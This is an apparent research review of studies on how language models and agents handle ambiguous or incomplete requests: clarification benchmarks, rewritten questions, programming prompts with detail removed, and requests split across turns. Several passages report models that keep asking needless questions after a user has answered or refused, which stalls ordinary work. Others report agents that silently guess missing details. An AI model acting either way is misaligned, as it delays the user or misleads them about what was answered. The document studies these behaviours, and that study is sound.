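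*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) assembled about 12,000 questions from AmbigQA and several other collections, some clear and some with one of eight kinds of ambiguity. These kinds include words with two meanings, such as "source of the Nile", which is also the name of a board game, and unclear pronouns, as in "When did he land on the moon?" Four more involve missing details, such as a time or a place. The models had to label each question as ambiguous or clear. ChatGPT was right 54.25% of the time, averaged over several ways of prompting it, and the smaller models labelled most questions as ambiguous. On the pronoun questions, half of which were clear, two versions of Meta's Llama 2 got scores that are possible only if each gave every question the same label.

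These labels are also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues count a question as ambiguous if it mentions an invented thing that no model could have heard of, but such a question may leave nothing out, and the model only lacks the knowledge to answer it. The four kinds of missing detail also share one pool of clear questions, so the clear questions aren't matched variants of the ambiguous ones.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

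CLAMBER tests whether models recognise ambiguity when told to look for it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie also examined what models do when nobody mentions ambiguity. They sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 425 were clear and 575 ambiguous, and added the 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous ones. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba in three ways:

1. The model answers the question, and the researchers check whether the answer is correct.
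2. The model judges whether the question is ambiguous.
3. Another model, GPT-5 nano, reads the responses from the first test and records whether each contains an answer, a clarification question or a refusal.

The models did this with and without Wikipedia passages about the question. These are the results without passages:

| Model | Labels an ambiguous question ambiguous | Labels a clear question ambiguous | Asks about an ambiguous question | Asks about a clear question |
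|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
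| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

All the models except GPT-4 labelled most of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. GPT-4o labelled 80.3% as ambiguous and asked for clarification on 0.5%. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity without showing it in their responses. They suggest that rewarding answers that look helpful during training teaches models not to express uncertainty, but they did not test this explanation.

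The second column weakens the claim that the models can detect ambiguity. GPT-4o also labelled 61.9% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B applied the label about equally often to both kinds, so its labels barely distinguished them. The instructions may have encouraged overuse of the label, because they described an ambiguous question as one that could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts, which is true of a great many questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 separated the two kinds best, labelling ambiguous questions as ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. A signal detection analysis is needed to work out how much of the models' failure to ask comes from missing the ambiguity and how much from a bias against asking.

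The models also labelled many of the rewrites ambiguous, with GPT-4o doing so for 65.4% of them. Some of these judgments are reasonable. For example, the rewrite about the Harry Potter film's cinema release doesn't mention a country, and films often open on different dates in different countries.

Models rarely asked for clarification, but some did so more often when the question was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on roughly 13 of the 575 ambiguous questions and 1 of the 425 clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more than any other model, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so its higher rate doesn't show better judgment about when to ask.

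Adding Wikipedia passages made models ask clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie think that models take the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. But the passages also helped some models distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear ones, so with the passages it asked for clarification more often on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. When GPT-4o judged whether questions were ambiguous, the passages made it label fewer of both kinds as ambiguous, but the gap between them grew from 18 to 27 points.

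Su and Cardie's coding scheme has no label for hedging or stated assumptions, so they count a model that gives both the premiere date and the cinema release date as simply answering. For a question about a film, giving both dates may be better than asking which one the user meant.

GPT-5 nano's labels are also inconsistent. A response with an answer and no question or refusal should count as answer-only. For GPT-4.1 on clear questions, GPT-5 nano found an answer in 99.5% of responses and no questions or refusals, yet it labelled only 93.4% as answer-only. This six-point gap is larger than the highest clarification rate, which is about 5%. The gap is too small to change the main result, but it makes the differences between models that rarely ask unreliable.

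The models are old, too. The newest of the ten, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025.

### Clear versions of the same question

Ambiguous questions differ from clear ones in more than ambiguity. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 68.7% of Su and Cardie's clear questions, 53.2% of the ambiguous ones, and 55.0% of the rewrites, which remove the ambiguity that the crowdworkers found. Ambiguity therefore may not explain the whole gap. The ambiguous questions may concern harder topics, and many rewrites ask about an obscure reading, such as a premiere. Comparing each question with a clear version of itself at least keeps the topic the same, and two studies from 2026 do this.

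In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) looked for underspecified questions in four widely used tests of factual knowledge. They used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to sort 3,824 questions. The share it labelled as underspecified ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote those questions to supply the missing details, and each model answered the other's rewrites so that neither benefited from its own wording. The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer, with 100 for a perfect match.

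| Test | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

Scores rose by 9 to 20 points on every dataset except TriviaQA, where GPT-4o gained less and Gemini lost slightly. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle conclude that many apparent failures come from the questions rather than the models.

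The researchers describe the gains as an upper bound because the models that rewrote the questions had the correct answers. For the question in the paper's title, the reference answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. A model given "Manchester City" could change "the championship" to "the Premier League", which would alter the question instead of clarifying it. The researchers checked that the rewrites share few words with the answers, but a rewrite can strongly hint at an answer without sharing any words with it.

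Qwen3-4B also made many mistakes. Its labels matched existing labels on 71% of one set of questions and labels checked by a linguist on 77% of another. It labeled as underspecified a question about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. This question is hard, and historians may disagree about the disease, but the user's meaning is clear. The 53.4% figure for FRAMES may therefore include many questions that are difficult but not underspecified.

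In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 86,052 real questions with pictures from Korean websites and kept 653, after removing those that were unsuitable, too easy or answerable without the picture. GPT-5.1 wrote an explicit version of each question, and three people checked it. For example, one user shows a picture of a ceiling and asks "How do I remove this?" The explicit version asks how to remove the metal fitting that remains after taking down a white ceiling hook.

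A language model scored the answers against a list of up to five points. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% on the original questions to 57.6% on the explicit ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 48.5% to 56.7%. The smallest model, GPT-5 nano, rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Larger models seem better at working out what the user left unsaid. A smaller test with 100 English questions gave gains of only 3.2 to 6.6 points. GPT-5 nano gained the least there, so small models don't always benefit most from explicit questions.

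Choi and colleagues also let GPT-5 search the web, which raised its score on the original questions to 55.6%. That was still below the 57.6% it scored on explicit questions without search. A model can't usefully search for "How do I remove this?" until it works out what "this" is.

But the explicit questions not only state what the user wants but also describe the picture, and one names the video game it comes from. Some of the gain may therefore come from help in recognising objects. The experiment can't show whether a model misunderstood the user or failed to identify the hook.

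Neither study records how often the models asked, and a sensible reply such as "Which championship?" would simply get a low score.

### Conversations of several turns

A user can also reply to a clarification question without settling it. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote and collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarification question, and used language models to simulate six kinds of user. One replies precisely, one refuses to say more, and the other four are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves or get a fact wrong. In each of the resulting 6,120 conversations, the tested model chooses whether to answer or ask at each of two or three turns. The benchmark treats answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking as correct otherwise.

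| Model | Correct after a precise reply (should answer) | Correct after a vague reply (should ask) | Correct after a refusal (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues' conclusion that models ask too little, especially later in a conversation, fits Qwen2.5-7B, which usually answered regardless of what the user had said, but most of the other models asked too much. Eight of the ten models did better after a vague reply than after a precise one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept asking in 63% of the conversations where the user had just given a precise reply, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking in 85% of those where the user had refused to say more.

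Some of these extra questions may be reasonable. The researchers did not list the details that each request needs, so one precise reply doesn't always supply them all. Someone who asks how to reach London and then says they are starting from Leeds still hasn't said whether they want to drive or take the train.

The evidence that models get worse as conversations go on is also weaker than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy falls from 75.1% in the first turn to 56.3% in the second, but the second-turn figures seem to count a model as correct only if it was also correct in the first turn. If so, they would fall even if a model judged equally well each time. Claude's average second-turn accuracy across the six kinds of user is 74.8%, and 75.1% of 74.8% is about 56%. The same multiplication reproduces the second-turn figures of all ten models to within one percentage point. Three models, including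 Claude, score higher in the third turn than in the second, but the third turn includes only users who call for another question, which favours models that ask a lot.

### Whether newer models still rarely ask

Dutta and colleagues gave two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the ambiguous factual questions in AmbigQA without any guidance about ambiguity. Both models mostly tried to answer in the first turn, often assuming the best-known reading, such as the American version of a programme or the film instead of the radio play. Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, about as many as GPT-5.4.

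Dutta and colleagues don't report how often the models asked, but their results give a rough indication. They turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading that a simulated user might have in mind. A model that always answered each question at once with the same reading would match the user in at most 1,142 conversations, or 31%. Claude Opus 4.6 made no wrong assumptions and asked no wasted questions in 30.50% of conversations, and GPT-5.4 did the same in 31.84%, as one would expect if both models nearly always guessed.

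In other tests, models ask far more. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) let each model use up to five turns to ask questions before committing to an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 1.38 turns on average and GPT-5.4 nano used 1.45. All the requests were ambiguous, but the researchers kept only those whose ambiguity is visible in the wording and that have no dominant reading, which excluded much of what makes AmbigQA hard.

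Three of these studies tested GPT-4.1. It asked about 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test and averaged 1.20 questioning turns per conversation in Ta and colleagues' test. In the first turn of ClarifyMT-Bench, where every request is ambiguous, it asked 77.7% of the time. The model is the same, so the difference comes from the tests. One likely cause is that ClarifyMT-Bench explicitly presents asking as one of two options. Another is that a model can hardly fulfil some of its requests, such as "Help me write a report", without more information.

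Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make models better at asking for clarification. On ClarifyMT-Bench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 64.2% across the six kinds of user, below GPT-4.1's 72.1%, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored below its ordinary model V3. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) compares complete programming tasks with ambiguous ones. Models that reason at length before responding wrote better code for the complete tasks but did not ask substantially better clarification questions about the ambiguous ones.

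Models therefore still rarely ask for clarification when nothing prompts them to consider asking and the ambiguity is hard to see. None of these studies measures how often a model from 2026 asks about clear and ambiguous questions under the same conditions, so it is still unknown whether newer models have become more selective about when they ask.

### What two levels can and cannot show

Two levels of ambiguity are enough to show that a model treats clear and ambiguous questions differently, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in Su and Cardie's test. If each ambiguous question is matched with a clear variant, the experimenter can also attribute the difference to the missing information.

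But testing only two levels doesn't show where the behaviour changes or whether it changes gradually. Suppose an experimenter tests the two invented models from the first section on Daniel's requests at Levels 1 and 5. Model A's clarification rate rises from 0% to 98% and Model B's from 0% to 80%. These results look similar, although Model A switches abruptly and Model B shifts gradually. If the experimenter compared Levels 1 and 3 instead, Model B would look far more careful, because Model A almost never asks until Level 4.

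A group of "ambiguous" questions also mixes different degrees of ambiguity. In AmbigQA's development set, 23% of questions have two answers, 14% have three and 13% have four or more. If a model asks for clarification on 2% of the ambiguous questions, it might be asking rarely across all of them or often about the few vaguest. Telling these apart requires several versions of the same question, each with a little less information than the last.

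## Experiments that remove detail from questions and prompts

Several research teams have removed progressively more detail from complete requests and scored the text or code that models produced against what the complete request asked for. In some of these experiments the model never gets the missing detail, which tests how well it guesses what the user left out. In others it gets all the detail over several messages, which tests how well it revises an answer when the user supplies more.

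### Research questions with details removed

Wen and colleagues tested research agents, which search the web and scientific papers over many steps and then write a report. Three junior researchers had used one such agent, DR Tulu, rewording each question until they were satisfied with the report. DR Tulu couldn't take follow-up messages, so each new version had to be a complete query. Their rewording produced 203 pairs of first and final queries, which showed what people leave out.

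From questions in three existing tests, the team then removed the kinds of detail that the first queries had often lacked: scope, precise technical terms and preferences about the answer. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote each question up to four times:

- Without scope, a question about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation.
- Without precise terms, the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* became "a fungus".
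- Without preferences, a question about software plugins no longer asked for a detailed comparison of their strengths and weaknesses.
- The vaguest version left out all the important details.

Two of the researchers checked the 1,922 variants, revising 6% to sound more natural and 8% to obscure the technical terms properly.

They also tested whether such variants resemble what people write. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote the junior researchers' final queries in the same way, and GPT-4o tried to tell each of the 486 results from the first query the same researcher had typed. It identified the AI-written one 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, when guessing would give 50%. A person or a stronger model might do better. The test also concerns style more than content, since a natural-sounding variant may lack different details from the ones people forget.

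Three agents answered the questions: DR Tulu, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each report met the needs stated in the complete question. The scores are shown here out of 100.

| Test | Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | No precise terms | No important details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
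| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
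| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

Removing the scope or the precise terms generally had a larger negative effect than removing preferences. But on ScholarQA-Bench, seven of the nine effects of removing a single kind of detail were too small to distinguish from chance. The columns are only roughly comparable, because a question has a "no scope" version only if it had a scope to remove. Similarly, only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions stated a preference that could be removed.

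The agents lost between 26% and 65% of their scores on the vaguest questions, but these questions don't just combine the other three omissions. For ResearchQA, the team made 499 of them and only 539 variants with a single kind of detail removed, so the average question had about one kind to remove. If the vaguest version had removed only that, its score should have been close to those in the three columns before the last, but it was about half as high. This is probably because the team told GPT-5.4 mini to remove "all the important details", which allowed it to cut much more. The last column therefore shows what happens when a question becomes very vague, but gives little evidence of how missing scope and missing terms combine.

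Wen and colleagues also conclude that the two agents trained specifically for research do better than GPT-5.4 on complete questions but depend more on the user to specify everything. The scores only partly support this, because GPT-5.4 did best on ScholarQA-Bench's complete questions and lost a slightly larger share of its score than the research agents did on ResearchQA's vaguest questions.

Removing detail lowered DR Tulu's score on some questions but not others. It scored 100 on a question about how methotrexate treats moderate-to-severe eczema, and 100 again without the words "moderate-to-severe", because its report still covered severe cases. On another question, its score rose from 59 to 84 when "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent". But when the tonsillectomy question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the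 lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42.

The agents' sources supported their claims about as well as before. On the vaguest questions, citation precision (the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany) went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that vague questions don't lead to more invented claims, though the measure covers only claims with a citation. A user who checks the citations in the report on lung bleeding may find nothing wrong, even though the report answers a different question.

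### Why stated assumptions went with worse reports

The agents had no separate tool for asking, so asking the user anything meant stopping without a report. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the runs into those where the agent asked, those where it stated an assumption and went ahead, and those where it showed no awareness that anything was missing. Its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 192. These are the shares for the vaguest questions:

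| Agent | Test | Shows no awareness | States an assumption | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 87.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 86.1% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 48.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ResearchQA | 74.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | ScholarQA-Bench | 73.1% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | DeepResearch Bench | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.6% |
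| Tongyi | ResearchQA | 92.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Tongyi | ScholarQA-Bench | 84.0% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Tongyi | DeepResearch Bench | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Only GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions with any regularity, and it asked more as questions got vaguer. On ResearchQA, its clarification rate was 0% when questions lacked preferences, 1.7% when they lacked scope, 9.5% when they lacked precise terms and 18.1% when they lacked all important details. Asking also affects its scores, because a clarification question contains no report and presumably scores close to zero. If the average of 21.5 on ResearchQA's vaguest questions includes those runs, the reports GPT-5.4 did write averaged about 26.

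The label for no awareness also covers silent assumptions, where an agent noticed the gap but didn't mention it. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often the agents state assumptions when a question is complete, which may be quite often on DeepResearch Bench. DR Tulu stated an assumption in 37.9% of runs on that benchmark where only a preference was missing, compared with 11.1% on ResearchQA. The kind of task seems to affect how often an agent states assumptions at least as much as the missing detail does.

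Wen and colleagues then compared how much quality was lost in answered runs that stated an assumption and in those that showed no awareness of a gap. For three of the four kinds of variant, the runs with a stated assumption had lost more. This may be because a more damaging gap is probably easier to notice, and Wen and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. Nobody assigned the runs to these groups, so the comparison doesn't show that agents should leave their assumptions unstated.

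Suppose 100 questions have small gaps, which lower the score by 10 points, and 100 have large gaps, which lower it by 40, whatever the agent does. The agent states an assumption for 10 of the small gaps and 40 of the large ones. Runs with a stated assumption then lose an average of (10 × 10 + 40 × 40) / 50 = 34 points, and the other runs lose (90 × 10 + 60 × 40) / 150 = 22. Stating an assumption looks 12 points worse, although it has no effect on the score.

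The fungus question is probably a case of this kind. Given only "a fungus", DR Tulu said that it would interpret "trapping nets" in two ways, and its score fell from 75 to 25. Leaving this unsaid would hardly have helped it guess the species. To measure the effect of stating an assumption, an experimenter would have each agent answer the same questions twice, once told to state its assumptions and once told not to. The score would also have to reflect the main benefit of stating them, which is that the user can reply "no, I meant *Duddingtonia flagrans*", something nobody could do in this experiment.

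### Where the search terms came from

Wen and colleagues traced each word in the agents' searches to where it first appeared: the user's question, an earlier search, or a document already retrieved. Words found in none of these presumably came from the model's own knowledge. Removing a question's scope or precise terms generally lowered the share of search words that came from the user and raised the share with no visible source. Removing preferences made no significant difference.

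On the vaguest questions, all three agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less often. They retrieved more new documents, but none of them took more search terms from those documents, and DR Tulu and Tongyi took fewer. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents filled in the missing details with what they had learned in training, which may not match what the user wants.

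Part of the shift would occur even if the agents searched for the same things. Suppose an agent searches for "methotrexate moderate-to-severe eczema" in response to both versions of that question. The words "moderate-to-severe" count as the user's if the question includes them, but as the model's own knowledge if it doesn't, even though the agent has correctly guessed what the user meant. The jumps between topics and the extra documents are better evidence that the searches changed.

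### Programming tasks

Software tests can check code automatically, so it is practical to try many more levels of detail. *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) presents PartialOrderEval, which gives models 41 versions of each programming task. The tasks come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and ParEval, a set of scientific computing problems in C++. The ParEval tasks are 60 ordinary problems and 60 that require OpenMP, a system for running parts of a program in parallel.

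The minimal version has no description, only the name of the function to write, its inputs and any supporting code. For the fullest version, GPT-4.1 described a correct solution step by step. The other 39 versions cut that description down in three ways:

1. A language model summarises it in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words.
2. A program keeps a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs.
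3. A program deletes a continuous block containing 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences.

The researchers made four versions at each setting of the second and third methods, so that different details would go missing.

These versions are only partially ordered by detail, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked. A prompt with paragraphs 1 and 2 has more detail than one with paragraph 1 alone. But if one prompt explains the output format and another of the same length explains what to do with empty input, neither is more detailed. Zi and colleagues therefore rank versions only within one method, by word limit or by the share of text that remains. This still ranks them by amount of text rather than content, since a random 40% of the paragraphs can lack a crucial one that a random 20% includes.

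The pass rate, the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test, generally rose with detail. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 28.0% of the Python problems with no description, 79.9% with a 50-word summary, 86.0% with 100 words and 92.1% with 200 words, but its pass rate fell to 86.0% with the full description. On the OpenMP problems, the pass rate rose more slowly, from 48.3% with no description to 80.0% with 200 words and 96.7% with the full description. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) varied the detail in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, and more detail didn't always help. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B solved 39.57% of Java tasks with a basic system prompt, 42.17% with a more detailed one and 37.83% with an even more detailed one.

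Even a minimal prompt can reveal the task through the function's name. One ParEval function is called "prefixSum", from which a programmer, and presumably a model, can infer that it should compute running totals. Such names may be why Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could solve almost half of the OpenMP problems without a description.

Which information is removed also matters more than how much. Given a random 80% of the description's paragraphs, the same model solved 74.7% of the Python problems, fewer than with a 50-word summary of the whole description. Deleting paragraphs can remove a requirement completely, while a summary tends to keep a little about everything, so the two methods are not interchangeable ways of making a request vaguer.

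These curves are hard to interpret mainly because GPT-4.1 drafted the fullest prompts from correct solutions. Those prompts and the summaries explain how to solve the problem as well as what the user wants. For example, a 25-word version of the running-totals task includes instructions to divide the input into chunks, compute local sums and synchronise the threads. On the OpenMP problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's pass rate rose from 66.7% with the original ParEval prompts to 96.7% with the fullest ones. The original prompts already state the task, so much of this gain probably comes from the programming advice. On HumanEval, where the problems are easier, the original prompts did as well as the fullest ones.

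Zi and colleagues rewrote 25 of the most detailed ParEval prompts until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B reached a pass rate of at least 80%, so its high scores on the most detailed prompts are partly a result of the rewriting. They also told models to write only the function body on the HumanEval problems, which left no room to ask a question. Their curves show how accuracy depends on detail, but not when a model would have asked for more.

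### Requests split across several messages

In the studies so far, the model gets no information beyond the request. Laban and colleagues instead cut each complete request into pieces, such as the five short statements of the snowball problem, and have GPT-4o mini play a user who reveals at most one piece per message. The first piece always gives the general aim. After that, GPT-4o mini picks the piece that best fits the conversation, so if the model asks about the melting snowballs, the next message should cover them. The model gets credit for its best answer at any point, and the conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the pieces run out.

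They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with about 100 requests for each task and ten conversations per request. Compared with getting the original request in one message, models scored 39% lower on average when the information came piece by piece. When they got all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

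| Task | Original request | All pieces at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. For each request, Laban and colleagues compared the 90th percentile of the ten scores (a good run) with the 10th (a poor run). Splitting the request lowered the scores of good runs by only 16% on average, but it more than doubled the gap between good and poor runs, to about 50 points. So a model that fails in one conversation may succeed in another with the same information.

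To test whether the number of pieces matters, Laban and colleagues took 31 requests with eight pieces each and merged pieces to make versions with one to seven. Every version of a request has the same content.

| Number of pieces | GPT-4o, good run | GPT-4o, poor run | GPT-4o mini, good run | GPT-4o mini, poor run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 87 | 38 | 68 | 23 |
| 3 | 91 | 45 | 77 | 13 |
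| 4 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 16 |
| 5 | 94 | 29 | 65 | 13 |
| 6 | 87 | 26 | 68 | 10 |
| 7 | 90 | 23 | 65 | 10 |
| 8 | 90 | 19 | 69 | 13 |

The largest drop comes with the first split. Laban and colleagues conclude that once a user spreads the information over more than one message, the number of pieces hardly matters. That fits GPT-4o mini from three pieces onward, but the scores for GPT-4o's poor runs kept falling, from 38 with two pieces to 19 with eight. The researchers also note that requests with eight pieces are unusually complex, as most had three to five. Half of such a request still leaves out a lot, which may be why performance dropped so much with only two pieces.

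Going from one piece to two also changes two things at once, because the first message becomes incomplete and the conversation gets longer. A small test with translation helps to separate them. The simulated user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated it about as well as when they had the whole document from the start. A longer conversation isn't harmful in itself, at least when each part can be finished without knowing what comes later. (The score they used is not very sensitive to errors that span several sentences.)

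### Information that arrives late and information that never arrives

The user has supplied everything by the last message of these split conversations, so a model that waited until then to answer could in principle do as well as with the complete request. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, waiting would not have helped, because the user never supplies the missing scope or species. A low score in that experiment means that the agent failed to guess what the user wanted or asked instead of answering, whereas a low score in a split conversation can also mean that the model had all the information and didn't use it properly.

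There is direct evidence for the last of these. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the user's information, on four of the six tasks:

| How the information arrives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, then a final message repeating all of them | 76.6 | 66.5 |
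| One piece at a time, each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

After the final message, GPT-4o had every piece in one place and had already had several chances to answer, but it still scored 14 points lower than when it got the same pieces in a new conversation. Something earlier in the conversation must have interfered, probably the model's own wrong guesses. Other results support this explanation. Models' answers grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs they wrote in split conversations were 27% longer than those for complete requests. The models may have kept parts of earlier attempts that they no longer needed.

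Laban and colleagues also found that models did worse when they answered early. On the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth and 64.4 when it first tried in the last fifth. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for stated assumptions, because the researchers did not control when the models answered. The average for late answers may also be inflated because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured progress against the conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt always fell in the last fifth.

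The experiment is a poor test of whether asking helps. The simulated user reveals another piece whether the model asks, discusses the problem or guesses wrongly, so a model that never asks still receives every piece. This may be why GPT-4o's average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2 when the researchers told it that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its score rose about 7 points on Python code and fell 6 on calling software functions.

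If Daniel writes "Write to my landlord" and later adds that the tap drips and that he is home on 12 June, a model can guess wrongly at first and still end up with the right email, as long as it drops the wrong guess. If he sends only the first message and goes to work, the model has to guess the missing details or wait for him to come back.

### Split requests on newer models

Laban and colleagues first tested models from 2025 or earlier, and later repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Laban expects larger losses with real users, who, unlike the simulated user, sometimes change their minds halfway through.

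*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the test to systems that look up documents before answering. Rewording the question as a set of conversational clues was enough to make some systems perform worse. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it as the conversation went on. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, and with some search methods, merging the conversation back into one request recovered the whole loss.

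Training can also reduce the loss. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, found that accuracy fell by up to 65% when information came in pieces. They trained models to keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation. Training only on school mathematics problems also improved accuracy on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained five models to hold off answering mid-conversation, then answer at the end as they would if they had received everything at once. This closed most of the gap. Such training teaches a model to wait for details that will come later, and these tests can't show what it would do if the details never came.

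## Experiments with agents given incomplete tasks

Suppose Daniel hands the whole repair to an agent that can read his email and calendar, write to Ms Okafor and book a plumber. He then leaves for work. If the agent asks him a question two minutes later, the job stops until he next looks at his phone. If it guesses, it may spend an hour arranging the wrong repair. Asking and guessing both cause bigger problems than they would in a chat, where Daniel reads each reply as it arrives.

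*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking questions of someone who has delegated a long task: a question interrupts what they are doing, the work pauses until they answer, and too many questions make them trust the agent less.

An agent can always ask a question in its last message, as some of Wen and colleagues' research agents did, but that ends the run. If the agent has a tool for asking the user, it can call the tool with a question and continue working once it has the answer. In the experiments of Pu and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI, a simulated user answers. It sees the complete request, the incomplete one and the details that differ, and supplies those details if the agent asks for them.

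### How LHAW makes a task incomplete

LHAW starts from complete tasks in three existing tests. In MCP-Atlas, agents answer requests using a range of online services. In TheAgentCompany, they do office work in a simulated software company, and in SWE-Bench Pro, they repair real software.

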